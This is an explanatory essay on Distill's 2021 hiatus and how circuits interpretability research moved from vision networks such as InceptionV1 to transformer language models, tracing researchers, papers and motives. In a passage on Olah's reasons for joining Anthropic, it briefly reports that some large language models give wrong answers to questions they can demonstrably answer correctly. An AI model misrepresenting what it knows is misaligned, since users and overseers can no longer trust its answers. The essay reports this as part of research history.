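# Distill's 2021 hiatus and the move of circuits research from vision models to language models

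## Vision circuits, Distill, and three reasons a research tool can be abandoned

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network by working out the computations its parts perform. Between 2017 and 2021, much of its best-known work was on image-recognition networks. A small group of researchers, first at Google and later at OpenAI, did most of that work and published it mainly in Distill, an online machine learning journal with interactive articles. In July 2021, Distill's editors put the journal on hiatus. By the end of that year, Chris Olah, who had led the group, was publishing on language models at Anthropic, a new AI company.

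The years of circuits research on vision models left behind methods, open-source software, a public website of neuron pictures, and a series of articles that stopped when more had been announced. Researchers may abandon a tool because it has stopped working, but they can also abandon one that still works because they care less about its purpose or because the person who maintained it has changed jobs. Finding out which of these happened first requires knowing what the group was doing.

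### Reading a car detector

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, which researchers call neurons. A neuron takes the outputs of neurons in the layer before it, multiplies each by a number (a weight), adds up the products, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x's are the outputs of earlier neurons, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. An earlier neuron excites the later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Training adjusts the weights over a great many examples until the network gives good answers. Because nobody chooses the weights by hand, even the people who built a network cannot say at first how it works.

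A convolutional network (CNN) processes images by applying the same small filters at every position. In his blog post *Conv Nets* (2014), Olah described it as a network with many identical copies of the same neuron. Each copy receives input from one small patch of the layer below. Because the copies share their weights, they all detect the same feature in different places (Guerzhoy, university lecture slides), and together they produce a map of where that feature occurs in the image.

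The group mainly studied InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), a CNN from 2014 that classifies photographs. It has around 10,000 neurons by Distill's count, few enough for a team to go through them one at a time. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed studying them this way.

One of these neurons detects cars. OpenAI's *Microscope*, a website with pictures of every neuron in several vision models, lists it as 4c:447, number 447 in layer 4c. Its inputs from the previous layer include 4b:373, which detects wheels, and 4b:237, which detects windows. In a CNN, two such neurons are connected by a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. Olah and colleagues found that wheels at the bottom of the car neuron's patch excite it, as do windows at the top. The weights can therefore be read as a reasonable description of a car, with windows above wheels.

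A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as a wheel or a curve at a given angle. A circuit is a group of features, with the weights connecting them, that carries out a recognisable computation. In this example, the circuit consists of the wheel, window and car features and the grids of weights between them. In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah compared understanding a network to reading an unfamiliar program with variables like is_wheel, is_window and is_car. The instructions make no sense until the reader knows what the variables hold, so the researchers had to find out what each neuron responds to before they could read the weights. They looked for the photographs that activated each neuron most, and they used feature visualization, which optimizes an image to strongly activate a chosen neuron.

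Some circuits are larger and span several layers. InceptionV1 has two mirrored pathways for detecting dog heads, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other at each step and lead to neurons that respond to a head facing either way. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training could produce something so orderly, since a detector for any jumble of eyes, fur and snout would have been simpler. They also insisted that such interpretations are testable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

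The car neuron also shows a problem with the method. In the next layer, InceptionV1 spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that mostly respond to other things, especially dogs, and has no pure car detector. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and believed that it lets a network use fewer neurons, because later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two seldom appear together. But superposition makes the network harder to read, because it produces polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Neuron 4e:55, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 connections, and nobody can consider them separately. In 2020 the group already regarded this as a major obstacle to its programme.

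Spending thousands of hours on one network makes more sense if the findings carry over to others. Olah and colleagues conjectured that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks, which they called universality. They supported this with examples of curve detectors in InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network. They called this evidence anecdotal, and all four models are CNNs.

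### How a transformer differs

A transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, and every layer adds to these numbers. The running total is called the residual stream. There are two kinds of layer. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which move information from one token's residual stream to another's. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer contains neurons much like those described above and works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a prediction of the next token.

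Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that an attention head splits into two parts that one can study separately. If x stands for the residual streams of all the tokens, then

A = softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x)

is the attention pattern, which sets how much each token takes from each of the others. A second product of weight matrices, W_O W_V, sets what gets copied. In a CNN the weights between two positions are the same for every picture. In a transformer the pattern A depends on the text itself, so the connections between positions change with every input.

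Elhage and colleagues wrote that details like these called for a "pretty different" approach from the one used on InceptionV1. The residual stream, for example, has no natural units to inspect. If one rotated the whole space and adjusted the weights to match, the model would behave the same way, so the architecture gives no reason to expect any single coordinate to mean something. The MLP layers do have neurons, but the team reported much less success understanding them and mostly studied models without MLP layers. Those models had at most two layers, while OpenAI's 2020 large language model, GPT-3, has 96.

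The idea of a circuit nevertheless carried over to transformers. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers extracted a complete circuit of 12 nodes and 9 edges from a transformer that closes quotations with the matching mark. An early MLP layer produces one signal for the presence of a quotation mark and another for its type. A later attention head uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second to the position of the closing mark. This circuit is as legible as the car detector, but the researchers got it by training a model with sparse weights. Superposition is still an obstacle in ordinary models. Anthropic's later note *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* lists it, and the polysemantic neurons that come with it, among the main difficulties in reading weights directly.

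### The order of events

- 20 March 2017: Distill launches. Nielsen (2017), in *Distill*, names Olah and Shan Carter, both of Google Brain, as the founding editors.
- 10 March 2020: Olah and colleagues, by now at OpenAI, publish *Zoom In*. It opens the Circuits thread, a series of short Distill articles on the inner workings of InceptionV1 and similar networks.
- 29 December 2020: OpenAI (2020) announces that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, is leaving to start a new project with "a handful of OpenAI colleagues". Olah leaves the same month.
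- 30 January 2021: *Curve Circuits* (2021) appears in the thread, with a hand-built copy of InceptionV1's curve detectors.
- 4 March 2021: Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, describe neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. One of them responds to photographs of Spider-Man, to drawings of him and to his written name.
- 8 April 2021: *Weight Banding* (2021) becomes the ninth and last article of the Circuits thread.
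- 2 July 2021: Distill (2021) begins a hiatus of one year, which the editors say they may extend indefinitely.
- 22 December 2021: Elhage and colleagues publish Anthropic's first paper on transformer circuits, with Olah as the last of its 25 authors.

OpenAI's announcement does not mention Olah. The date of his departure comes from *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021), an 80,000 Hours podcast interview in which host Rob Wiblin introduced him as having led OpenAI's interpretability team "until last December". Commenters in the online discussion thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* also reported that Olah had announced his departure on Twitter.

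Olah therefore left OpenAI about six months before the hiatus, so the hiatus cannot have caused his departure. It did not end the series on vision circuits either. The last article came out almost three months before the notice, and the editors, who cited burnout and doubts about the journal format, expressly allowed existing threads to continue. The thread's page still includes a statement that more articles are to come. The hiatus did change where the next work appeared. On the home page of Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the researchers explain that they would previously have submitted to Distill, but with the journal on hiatus they built their own website.

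The publication dates are less informative about the departure. Several vision articles came out after it, including one on CLIP that Olah co-wrote. But these articles take months to write, so those from early 2021 probably report work from 2020. They are weak evidence that the vision project was still going well.

### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

One possible reason for giving up a tool is technical obsolescence: the tool fails on the models of interest, or a better tool does the same job. There were grounds for expecting this in 2021. A method that names neurons one at a time is in difficulty wherever most neurons are polysemantic. Size was another worry. In the 80,000 Hours interview Olah put the largest circuit that anyone had carefully understood at about 50,000 parameters, when the largest language models had hundreds of billions. (Olah was optimistic about closing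 the gap, partly because recurring patterns can simplify a large network a great deal.)

A tool can also lose relevance when it still works but the models it explains are no longer the ones people most want to understand. Olah and colleagues anticipated this in *Zoom In*. They wrote that if universality turned out to be mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few models of particular importance to society and hope that these "stop changing every year". GPT-3 came out two months later. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues said they were studying transformers because of the growing use of language models and the harmful behaviours that appear in them after training.

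The remaining explanation is a shift in field attention, meaning the share of researchers, money, software upkeep and publication that a subject receives. *Zoom In* gives an example, though to make a different point. It says microscopes languished for around fifty years before Robert Hooke's *Micrographia* made them a scientific instrument. Attention can matter a great deal in a field this small. The whole Circuits thread lists nine contributors, and OpenAI credited three main contributors to Microscope. With so few people working on a subject, outsiders can mistake a couple of career moves for the judgment of the whole community.

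A tool loses relevance when the models it studies come to matter less, and it loses attention when researchers move to other subjects. The two are easy to confuse because the first often causes the second. If image models are still widely used and a tool still works on them, but nobody carries on with it, then loss of attention explains its abandonment better than loss of relevance does.

To sort the cases, it helps to ask whether anyone tried the tool on newer models before dropping it, whether it failed there, and whether it worked when someone returned to it.

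If nobody tried the method on a transformer, a demonstrated failure cannot be why it was abandoned, although people may have expected it to fail. If somebody tried and failed, that favours technical obsolescence, but how strongly depends on the effort. The InceptionV1 group spent thousands of hours on single neurons, so one person's brief attempt on a transformer would not be a comparable test. A later success on InceptionV1 would count against technical obsolescence, but only in part. Suppose a researcher uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small added network that re-expresses a model's activations as a few active features out of many, to separate the cats from the cars in an InceptionV1 neuron like 4e:55. The subject was then still worth studying, and neglect may explain why it lay idle for so long. But the original method had also been stuck until a new tool was available.

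## Why Distill's editors stopped publishing in 2021

Distill's founders wanted explanations and interactive articles to count as academic work. Researchers who spent months on a clear explanation or an interactive diagram often got no credit unless they also wrote an ordinary paper about it. Distill's editors complained on the journal's home page that these proxy papers multiply effort and divide attention. A journal seemed to be the solution, so Distill reviewed its articles, registered with CrossRef, an agency that issues identifiers for academic publications, and got its articles into Google Scholar, which Nielsen expected to help authors get credit.

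The founders were also trying to reduce what Olah calls research debt. Olah compared it to technical debt in software in a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*. Just as programmers who rush leave messy code that others struggle to build on, scientists who rush leave poor explanations, bad notation and half-digested ideas that every newcomer has to get past before doing any research. Greydanus, who helped draft the essay announcing the hiatus, had praised Distill a year and a half earlier in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* (2020) for collecting the important ideas from a literature in which many papers were badly written, quickly outdated or wrong.

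Little money was involved. The editors were unpaid volunteers with research jobs elsewhere. The one endowment connected with the journal belonged to the Distill Prize, which was legally separate and offered $10,000 awards for clear explanations, whether or not Distill had published them. According to Distill, the prize started with $125,000 from Olah, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jeff Dean of Google, DeepMind and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. According to its *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning*, Open Philanthropy gave $25,000 of this mainly to encourage a deep understanding of machine learning systems and to meet researchers who could write clearly about them. It also hoped for better interpretability, but this was not a major consideration.

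### Overwork and criticism in 2018

A little over a year after Distill's launch, its editors had more work than they could handle. Distill (2018) reported more than a million unique readers and an average of 23 citations per paper, but only 12 papers. Most researchers lacked the design skills for the kind of article the editors wanted, so the editors had been helping them, which could take 20 to 80 hours per article. The editors called themselves "severely over-capacity" and admitted that some authors had gone through a slow and indecisive review. They also had not yet awarded the prize. They had received 59 submissions, including lecture series many hours long that they had no good way to evaluate, and they blamed part of the delay on their own perfectionism.

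Distill's editors changed their policy that August to consider only complete articles and evaluate them as they stood. If an editor had written a paper or could not be objective about it, an independent researcher would serve as acting editor. The editors also planned to recruit more editors and considered a larger team one of the most important conditions for the journal's long-term success.

Two months earlier Kent Anderson, a publishing executive, had questioned the journal's independence in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018). Anderson counted 26 authors and wrote that 21 were Google employees and 12 were Distill editors. These must be author credits rather than people, since Anderson got 12 by adding six articles by Olah, five by Shan Carter and one by Arvind Satyanarayan, who became an editor two months after publishing there. Google owned the web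 domain, and Anderson could find no sign that Distill was a separate organisation. The editors did not answer Anderson's email. Anderson found it tempting to dismiss Distill as a "corporate vanity journal", though it had some interesting elements, and advised it to leave Google and add an editorial board.

The blogger Downes replied that The Scholarly Kitchen is largely an advocacy blog for publishing companies, and that people already took Distill seriously without any of this. That may be true, but it does not answer the objection, because people can take a journal seriously even when it is too close to the people who run it.

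In their August update, the editors blamed the conflicts of interest on a small community in which many people knew one another, and they expected the problem to shrink as the team grew. The list of articles on Distill's site partly bears them out. Olah or Carter wrote or co-wrote 8 of the 12 papers that came out before the update, but only 5 of the 18 articles and threads that came after it. (The Circuits thread counts as one of the five, although it contains nine articles.)

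### The editors' reasons for the hiatus

By July 2021, Distill's editors had stopped believing in the idea behind the journal. They had meant it to be an adapter between traditional and online publishing. They expected that if a journal published explanations and interactive diagrams, universities and employers would reward people for making them, and more people would make them. The editors now thought both steps had failed. In their experience, open-minded institutions took a good article seriously wherever it appeared, and conservative ones did not change their minds because a journal had accepted it. They also thought the enormous amount of work held authors back more than the lack of a venue did. An article took 100 hours or more by the journal's own guidance, and few people had both the scientific and the design skills.

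The editors gave no figures for any of this, and some of their colleagues interpreted the same history differently. In *Blog Posts as Conference Contributions*, Bubeck, Dobre and colleagues announced a track for blog posts at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They thought Distill had reached only a small part of the community because it had no big conference behind it. On this view, academic status does attract authors, but an independent journal can offer too little of it in a field that publishes mostly at conferences. Bubeck and colleagues still agreed with the editors about the effort involved, calling Distill's visualizations daunting for most authors, and they restricted their own track to Markdown, a simple text format.

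Outsiders now also tend to attribute the closure to the effort involved. *Review and Analysis of Scientific Paper Embellishments* (2026), a paper on visual additions to scientific articles, states that Distill ceased publication because of the human effort its content required. The editors cited effort too, but they also thought the journal format made the work harder than necessary, and their main example was mentoring.

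Giving authors feedback and guidance remained the largest part of the editors' work, even after the 2018 reform. They had spent more than 50 hours on some early articles, about as long as it would have taken to write a short article themselves. They did not think this was a good way to distribute help, because advice is most useful at the start of a project and an article's foundations were usually set by the time it was submitted. Mentoring also put editors in an awkward position, because they had to champion an author for weeks and then accept or reject the article. Sometimes an editor contributed so much that the author offered co-authorship, which would have been a fair reward but would have kept the editor from judging the article independently. Passing the decision to a colleague did not solve the problem, because it meant one more Distill article with an editor's name on it.

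Critics treated articles by Distill's own editors as a sign of corruption. The editors answered that very few people enjoy making interactive articles, so the people who ran the journal were bound to be some of its main authors. They believed that each of these articles was a service to readers, and suspected that for every critic there were many happy readers who said nothing. Those arguments didn't address who judged the work, but the editors also pointed out that someone at arm's length made the decision. The suspicion persisted. To avoid it, the editors held back several of their own articles that they thought readers would value, even though they had started the journal to get more explanations published.

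Several volunteers had burned out, which made the editors think that Distill's structure was partly to blame. They wanted to support authors but had to reject some of them, and they wanted to write while also running an independent venue. They had set standards they could not sustain and had never settled how much they owed to the people who submitted. Reviews had also become much slower, and the editors were no longer sure that the process was worth the wait. They feared that a half-hearted Distill would discourage others from starting something better.

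The editors considered handing the journal to someone else but decided against it. They wrote that much of Distill's value lay in showing a "weird and idiosyncratic vision", and they preferred to preserve the journal as it was rather than dilute it with weaker editing. Their other complaints make the decision easier to understand. New volunteers would have faced the same conflict between mentoring authors and judging their work. Paid staff could have relieved the overwork, but they would still have had to reject authors they had coached.

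The editors expected most authors to publish their own work in future. Many physicists and much of the machine learning community already did so through arXiv, a public archive of papers. arXiv could not host interactive articles, so for those the editors recommended using Distill's free template and giving each article its own website, as the researcher David Ha had done with *World Models*. A separate site also gives authors from several institutions a neutral place to publish together. The editors acknowledged that peer review can catch errors, help junior researchers and make rival groups engage with one another. But they doubted that journals were good at any of this, and pointed out that the audience for most papers is the same handful of researchers who are asked to review them. They thought reviewers should concentrate on important or controversial papers. Reviewers had put far more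 energy into Distill's published discussions of such work than into routine reports.

None of these reasons concerns image models. The editors mentioned neither a decline in vision research nor a turn to language models.

There is little reason to suspect that the editors had also lost interest in vision and left that out of their explanation. They had already described the overwork and the conflict between mentoring and judging in August 2018, almost two years before GPT-3. In their acknowledgements, they thanked people who had helped them "over the last few years" with the decision, including how to wind the journal down. Vision circuits were also a minor part of what Distill published. By subject, about seven of the 30 articles and threads on its list come from work by Olah and various collaborators on looking inside networks that process images. Others are about speech recognition, Bayesian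 optimization or self-organizing systems, and a loss of interest in vision would have been a strange reason to turn their authors away.

Olah's move to a new company may still have affected the timing. The editors ran Distill in their spare time, and someone helping to start a company presumably has less of it. But a new job working on vision models would have had much the same effect.

### After the announcement

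Two more articles, the last on the journal's list, came out on 2 September 2021. *A Gentle Introduction to Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Reif and colleagues, 2021) explained networks that work on graphs, which are sets of connected points such as the atoms in a molecule or the people in a social network. Ameya Daigavane, Balaraman Ravindran and Gaurav Aggarwal wrote a companion piece, *Understanding Convolutions on Graphs* (2021). Both were probably already under review when the hiatus began, and the editors had promised that it would not affect such papers.

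The hiatus was planned to last until July 2022, but Distill did not return. Its policy page now has a notice that the hiatus is indefinite and that the journal no longer accepts submissions. In 2026, the home page still advertises the $10,000 prizes, but the editors describe Distill there as a journal that operated from 2016 to 2021. That period includes some months when it ran informally before the official launch.

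Several other venues have since taken over parts of what Distill did, but most were poor substitutes for a researcher with a new finding about a vision circuit. The ICLR track, as Bubeck and colleagues designed it, accepted only posts about papers that ICLR had already published, and nobody could write about their own work or their own institution's. *New open access journal on visualization and interaction* (Jessica, 2023) introduced the Journal of Visualization and Interaction, which covers how people understand and interact with information and technology, so an article about the weights of an image classifier would be at the edge of its scope at best.

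The closest replacement for Distill came from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a general online journal. When it opened for submissions in March 2022, its editors were already considering interactive articles and planned a committee to look into them. TMLR announced the resulting format, which allows interactive figures and videos, on 25 November 2025, more than four years after Distill's hiatus began.

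Tools for self-publishing have improved. *Bringing paper to life* is an article template on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and its developers present it as a direct continuation of Distill. Authors write in Markdown and don't need to know web programming. This removes some of the technical work that made Distill articles so laborious, but authors still have to come up with good diagrams.

### What vision researchers lost

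Besides publishing papers, the Circuits thread had an open Slack channel where outsiders could suggest articles or ask for a small project to start on, and it invited critical comments from experts in neighbouring fields. Distill handled its reviews through GitHub, a site for sharing code, and made them public when it published an article. It also published a debate over a much-discussed paper on adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to fool a network), with six comments and the original authors' responses. The thread gave outsiders a neutral place to contribute, rather than a company's website.

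During the hiatus, the editors left existing threads open and still allowed some commentary. A thread's previous authors decided which new articles to include, and an editor stepped in only if they disagreed. Even with the journal's permission, a thread could continue only as long as those authors were interested in it.

Self-publication made up for much of what was lost when Distill stopped publishing, at least for a well-staffed group. Anthropic's researchers followed Ha's example, and in some respects their own website suits them better than a journal would. Their *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) reports unfinished ideas and asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Distill's editors had wanted something similar in 2018, when they worried that their high standards led authors to hold back early results.

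A student working alone on an image network could use Distill's template for free, but it did not come with reviewers, advice or tens of thousands of readers. Bubeck and colleagues observed that researchers with successful blogs are mostly well established or work for companies with teams of designers and writers. Anthropic's site was not an obvious place for the student's work either. Anthropic's researchers wrote that they might add collaborations with other institutions, but the site is about transformer language models and belongs to one company. According to Distill's editors, outside authors feel less comfortable publishing on another group's site.

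The hiatus therefore probably made it harder for newcomers to continue the work on vision circuits. But it cannot explain why the people already doing that work stopped, since Anthropic's researchers lost the same journal and carried on without it. Anyone who wanted to write a tenth article on InceptionV1 could have done the same, or added it to the thread.

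## Who moved from vision to language models, and why

Nine people wrote the Circuits thread, and they did not move to language models as a group. Olah began working on language models when he helped found Anthropic, and Shan Carter later published there. Nick Cammarata contributed an idea to OpenAI's research on language models. The other six are not listed as authors on the Anthropic papers discussed below. Alexander Mordvintsev of Google, who had helped develop the group's methods, turned to self-organizing systems instead.

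### How Olah came to Anthropic

Olah joined Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, as an intern in 2015 and later became a research scientist there. According to *Who is Chris Olah?* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he then led OpenAI's interpretability team from 2018 to 2020. In his 2020 talk on circuits, Olah named four teammates at OpenAI (Cammarata, Gabriel Goh, Michael Petrov and Ludwig Schubert) and eight "friends at other orgs", including Carter and Mordvintsev. Distill's Slack channel on circuits had more than 300 members, but only about 20 were active, and about ten researchers were working on circuits projects.

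The group was far from finished with InceptionV1. Olah estimated that it understood about 3,000 of the network's 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers. He challenged the audience to understand one whole network, even if it took immense effort, and thought InceptionV1 was the obvious choice. Several drafts on circuits were still unpublished. Olah left OpenAI before the end of the year.

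Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes the departure of Olah, Dario Amodei and five others to concerns about AI safety. Those concerns could explain why they changed employers, but Olah, who had led the vision project, could have kept studying image models at the new company, Anthropic. Its founders chose language models instead. Amodei recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that they made interpretability a central part of Anthropic's direction and "crucially, focused it on LLM's" (large language models).

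### Author lists from 2021 to 2026

Distill lists eight authors for the article on CLIP's neurons. Anthropic's first paper on transformer circuits, which Elhage and colleagues published later the same year, has 25. Olah is the only person on both lists and the only one of the 25 who wrote for the Distill Circuits thread.

The 25 names on the paper make Anthropic's interpretability effort look larger than it was. The company had just 17 employees when Olah gave his interview to 80,000 Hours earlier that year, and the paper credits people who built the computing infrastructure as well as those who did the research. None of Olah's co-authors came from the Circuits thread.

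In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied superposition in small networks. They introduced the problem with an imaginary image classifier in which each neuron responds to exactly one visual feature, so Olah's new team was still working on a problem he had encountered in InceptionV1. Olah was again the only Circuits author on the paper.

Carter appeared next, as a coauthor of *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023). The paper extended the same research to overfitting, where a network memorizes its training examples instead of learning something more general. In the 2020 talk, Olah had described Carter as being outside OpenAI, and by January 2023 Carter was at Anthropic. A year later, Olah, Carter and three others wrote up the Anthropic interpretability team's priorities.

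By 2026 the authors had changed again. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) investigated how the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions. Olah was again the only one of the 16 authors from the Circuits thread. Three months later Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Liang's (2026) slides about that paper list 16 authors, and neither Olah nor anyone else from the Circuits thread is among them.

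Olah had not left the field, though. In June 2026, a month before that paper came out, Quiroz-Gutierrez described him as Anthropic's interpretability research lead. Even a research lead's name can be missing from a major paper, so a missing name is weak evidence that anyone else has given up a subject.

Three other people who had written for Distill also worked on these papers, but none had written there about vision circuits. Amanda Askell had co-written an article on why AI safety needs social scientists, Martin Wattenberg had written about t-SNE, a method for plotting complicated data in two dimensions, and Adam Pearce had helped write the introduction to graph neural networks. Anthropic recruited from the people around Distill, but the overlap is mostly in clear explanation and data visualization.

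### Those who did not go to Anthropic

Cammarata's case is useful because it separates a change of subject from a change of employer. William S, in *William S's Shortform*, describes three years on OpenAI's alignment team, from 2021 to 2024. William S spent part of that time refining an idea of Cammarata's into a method that uses a language model to write explanations of the features in language models. William S then managed a team of four that tried to understand such features in context and released an open-source tool called the transformer debugger. (William Saunders, one of the core authors of Anthropic's 2026 paper on emotions, appears to be the same person.)

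OpenAI's interpretability research therefore continued after Olah left, and it turned to language models as well. The company was still publishing on transformer circuits in 2025, when its researchers extracted the circuit that closes quotations. This makes it harder to attribute the whole change to Olah's career. OpenAI had lost its best-known advocate of reading neurons, and the people who continued the research could have chosen to finish InceptionV1, but they had good reasons to prefer language models, since OpenAI was building them. One idea from Cammarata doesn't show how Cammarata spent those years, so this is better evidence that the company changed direction than that Cammarata did.

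Goh, Petrov, Schubert and Chelsea Voss worked with Olah on both the CLIP article and the Circuits thread. Ben Egan and Swee Kiat Lim contributed only to the thread. Their absence from Anthropic's papers doesn't show whether they moved to language models or kept working on vision. They may have continued interpretability research elsewhere, taken a different job at OpenAI, or left research.

At Google, Mordvintsev co-wrote three of Distill's articles on visualizing image networks, including the one that introduced most readers to feature visualization. While the Circuits thread was still running, Mordvintsev became the first author of another Distill thread, on designing robust self-organizing systems, in which many simple parts acting locally produce an overall pattern. This move away from interpreting vision models began before Anthropic existed.

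Wattenberg, who had also worked at Google, was at Harvard by the time of the 2022 paper with Anthropic. The Berkman Klein Center's page *Martin Wattenberg* lists a December 2025 publication about an interpretability dashboard. Neel Nanda, the second author of Anthropic's first transformer circuits paper, leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He explained the team's turn towards practical tests on current models in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Researchers therefore moved in several directions, some of them between companies that were already studying language models.

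A significant community was already trying to interpret language models before researchers arrived from vision, as Olah pointed out in *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, his 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours. Much of its work tested whether a particular linguistic property, such as part of speech, could be predicted from a model's activations at various depths. Olah also liked a paper from Google that plotted how a model's representation of a word changes with context. Uses of "die" fell into separate clusters, one for the German article and another for death. So much research focused on one language model, BERT, that people called the work BERTology.

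Olah admired this work, but he thought none of it had quite reached the kind of mechanistic explanation he trusted most. Elhage and colleagues likewise wrote that nobody had yet attempted anything comparable to the Circuits thread for language models. Olah took a style of research to Anthropic and applied it to a subject that already had its own researchers.

### Olah's case for large models

In the interview, Olah explained at length why he joined Anthropic. He thought that ever larger models were practically inevitable, short of something dramatic, and that they differed in kind from small ones. For example, some of the largest language models gave wrong answers to questions they could demonstrably answer correctly. Olah thought "bullshit" might be a more accurate word for this than "lying". Researchers couldn't have studied the problem in a small model, which struggles to produce a coherent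 sentence. If the most important safety problems appear only in large models, researchers have to study those, and they can either wait for somebody else's or help build their own.

Olah estimated that waiting would leave them one to three years behind. Researchers at a company that trained large models might lag by six months to a year if they were not closely involved in the training. An academic lab with a couple of GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing, would be much further behind. Access to a finished model would not close the gap, because such models are too big for the usual research software and few people outside the training teams know how to work with them. Anthropic was already spending tens of millions of dollars a year on a computing cluster for this purpose.

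Olah had another argument for people who believe that large models are inherently dangerous. He thought they should want a dramatic slowdown, perhaps a moratorium on models above a certain size. But he did not expect one without compelling evidence of the danger, and he saw no way to get that evidence without working on large models.

Rob Wiblin, the host, objected that a safety company building large models may speed up the development it is worried about. Olah shared some of this concern, and especially feared a race in which companies cut corners on safety. But he expected Anthropic to have a small effect on the pace of development and a large benefit for safety research. As an illustration, he supposed that access to large models might make safety research 20 times as effective. He had not measured this, but he said his belief in a large multiplier was his most important consideration.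 Someone who thinks the multiplier is closer to two could accept the rest of his argument and still doubt that Anthropic was worth founding.

Large models also interested Olah for a scientific reason. As developers make a language model bigger, its average error falls remarkably smoothly, following a power law:

y = a·xᵏ

Here y is the error, x is the size of the model, and a and k are constants, with k negative because the error falls as the model grows. Particular abilities, such as arithmetic, instead appear suddenly once models reach some size. Olah and his colleagues suspected that a change in the underlying circuits causes these jumps, and they wanted to look for it. Looking for it requires a series of models of increasing size, ideally trained by the people studying them.

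### Why language

All of Olah's argument supports studying large models, but much less of it supports choosing language models over image models. His example of safety research that had depended on a state-of-the-art model was the work on CLIP's neurons, and CLIP processes images. He could have followed his argument by moving from InceptionV1, which was small and seven years old, to the largest image models available.

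In 2021 the largest models were language models, and Anthropic was training its own. Olah thought the company's most likely business would be building large models and making them safe. For a researcher who wanted to work closely with the people training a model, language was the natural choice at Anthropic, and perhaps the only practical one. Amodei now hopes interpretability will give the company a commercial advantage, especially in industries where customers will pay for explanations. This doesn't make Olah's concern about safety less sincere, but it means that from the beginning it was hard to separate the judgment about which models matter from the decision about where to put money and staff.

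Access to companies' models also mattered less at first than it might seem. A university could easily have trained the tiny models in which Elhage and colleagues made their early discoveries. They planned to follow these up in larger models, where access would matter more. When Wiblin asked what researchers with small budgets could do, Olah recommended interpretability, because one organisation can train a model once and many outsiders can then study it. He left open how companies could share their models safely. His estimate of a one-to-three-year delay applies when they don't share them.

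### What Olah thought of the vision methods

Olah advised newcomers to read the Circuits thread carefully and did not argue that its methods had failed. He thought that anyone who looked closely at a neural network would probably find something nobody had seen before. He listed progress on language models among the discoveries likely to have the most impact, along with recurring patterns in circuits and larger-scale structures.

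He also did not yet know how well the methods would work on language. He had switched "very recently", called himself an "amateur" in the new area and had done only preliminary work. He and his colleagues had already reverse-engineered a couple of simple circuits connected with meta-learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its input, and this had seemed quite easy. He saw no fundamental obstacle, but he thought others were entitled to be sceptical until somebody had shown it could be done.

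Olah had worries about the whole approach. He worried most about scale. He thought he might mean only that the chance of success was above 50% when he called himself optimistic. Polysemantic neurons also troubled him, because a researcher who has found two meanings in a neuron can never be sure there isn't a third. He wondered whether the problem might go away in very large models, or whether somebody could unfold a network into a bigger one whose neurons each had a single meaning. These doubts applied to language models at least as much as to image models, so they are a poor explanation for the switch.

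The interview should be read with caution because Olah was recruiting. He spent part of it advertising for two kinds of engineer and a security specialist, and Wiblin told listeners who found the technical parts difficult to skip ahead to the chapter on Anthropic. A founder who needs staff is likely to dwell on why the new work is important, and less likely to talk about boredom with the old work or quarrels with a former employer. Olah admitted to some bias himself, although he was talking about his own style of research.

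But a recruiter gains little by calling himself an amateur, so that part is probably reliable. Amodei's essay and the introduction to the 2021 paper give much the same account of why the team studies language models, but both come from Anthropic, so they add little independent support. Amodei warns that his history of the field reflects what he saw at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. He dates the end of the vision-model era to 2020, the year he and Olah left OpenAI.

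Olah's later work at Anthropic is better evidence that polysemantic neurons weren't why he left vision, because he met the same problem in language models and kept working on them. His team quickly found attention heads that copied text and continued patterns, as well as a few neurons with a clear meaning. But Amodei writes that the vast majority of neurons were an incoherent mixture of words and concepts, and that this blocked progress for a while. Such neurons had also held the group up in InceptionV1. The team looked for a new method, which turned out to be the sparse autoencoder.

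Some of the team's newer methods would be hard to take back to an image classifier. Anthropic has trained its model Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text. The 2026 paper on a global workspace introduced a technique called the Jacobian lens, which uses the words a model might say as labels for what is going on inside it. The researchers take the residual stream at some layer, h_ℓ, and calculate how a tiny change there would alter the residual stream at the final layer, at the same token and all later ones. They average the result over a thousand prompts:

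J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

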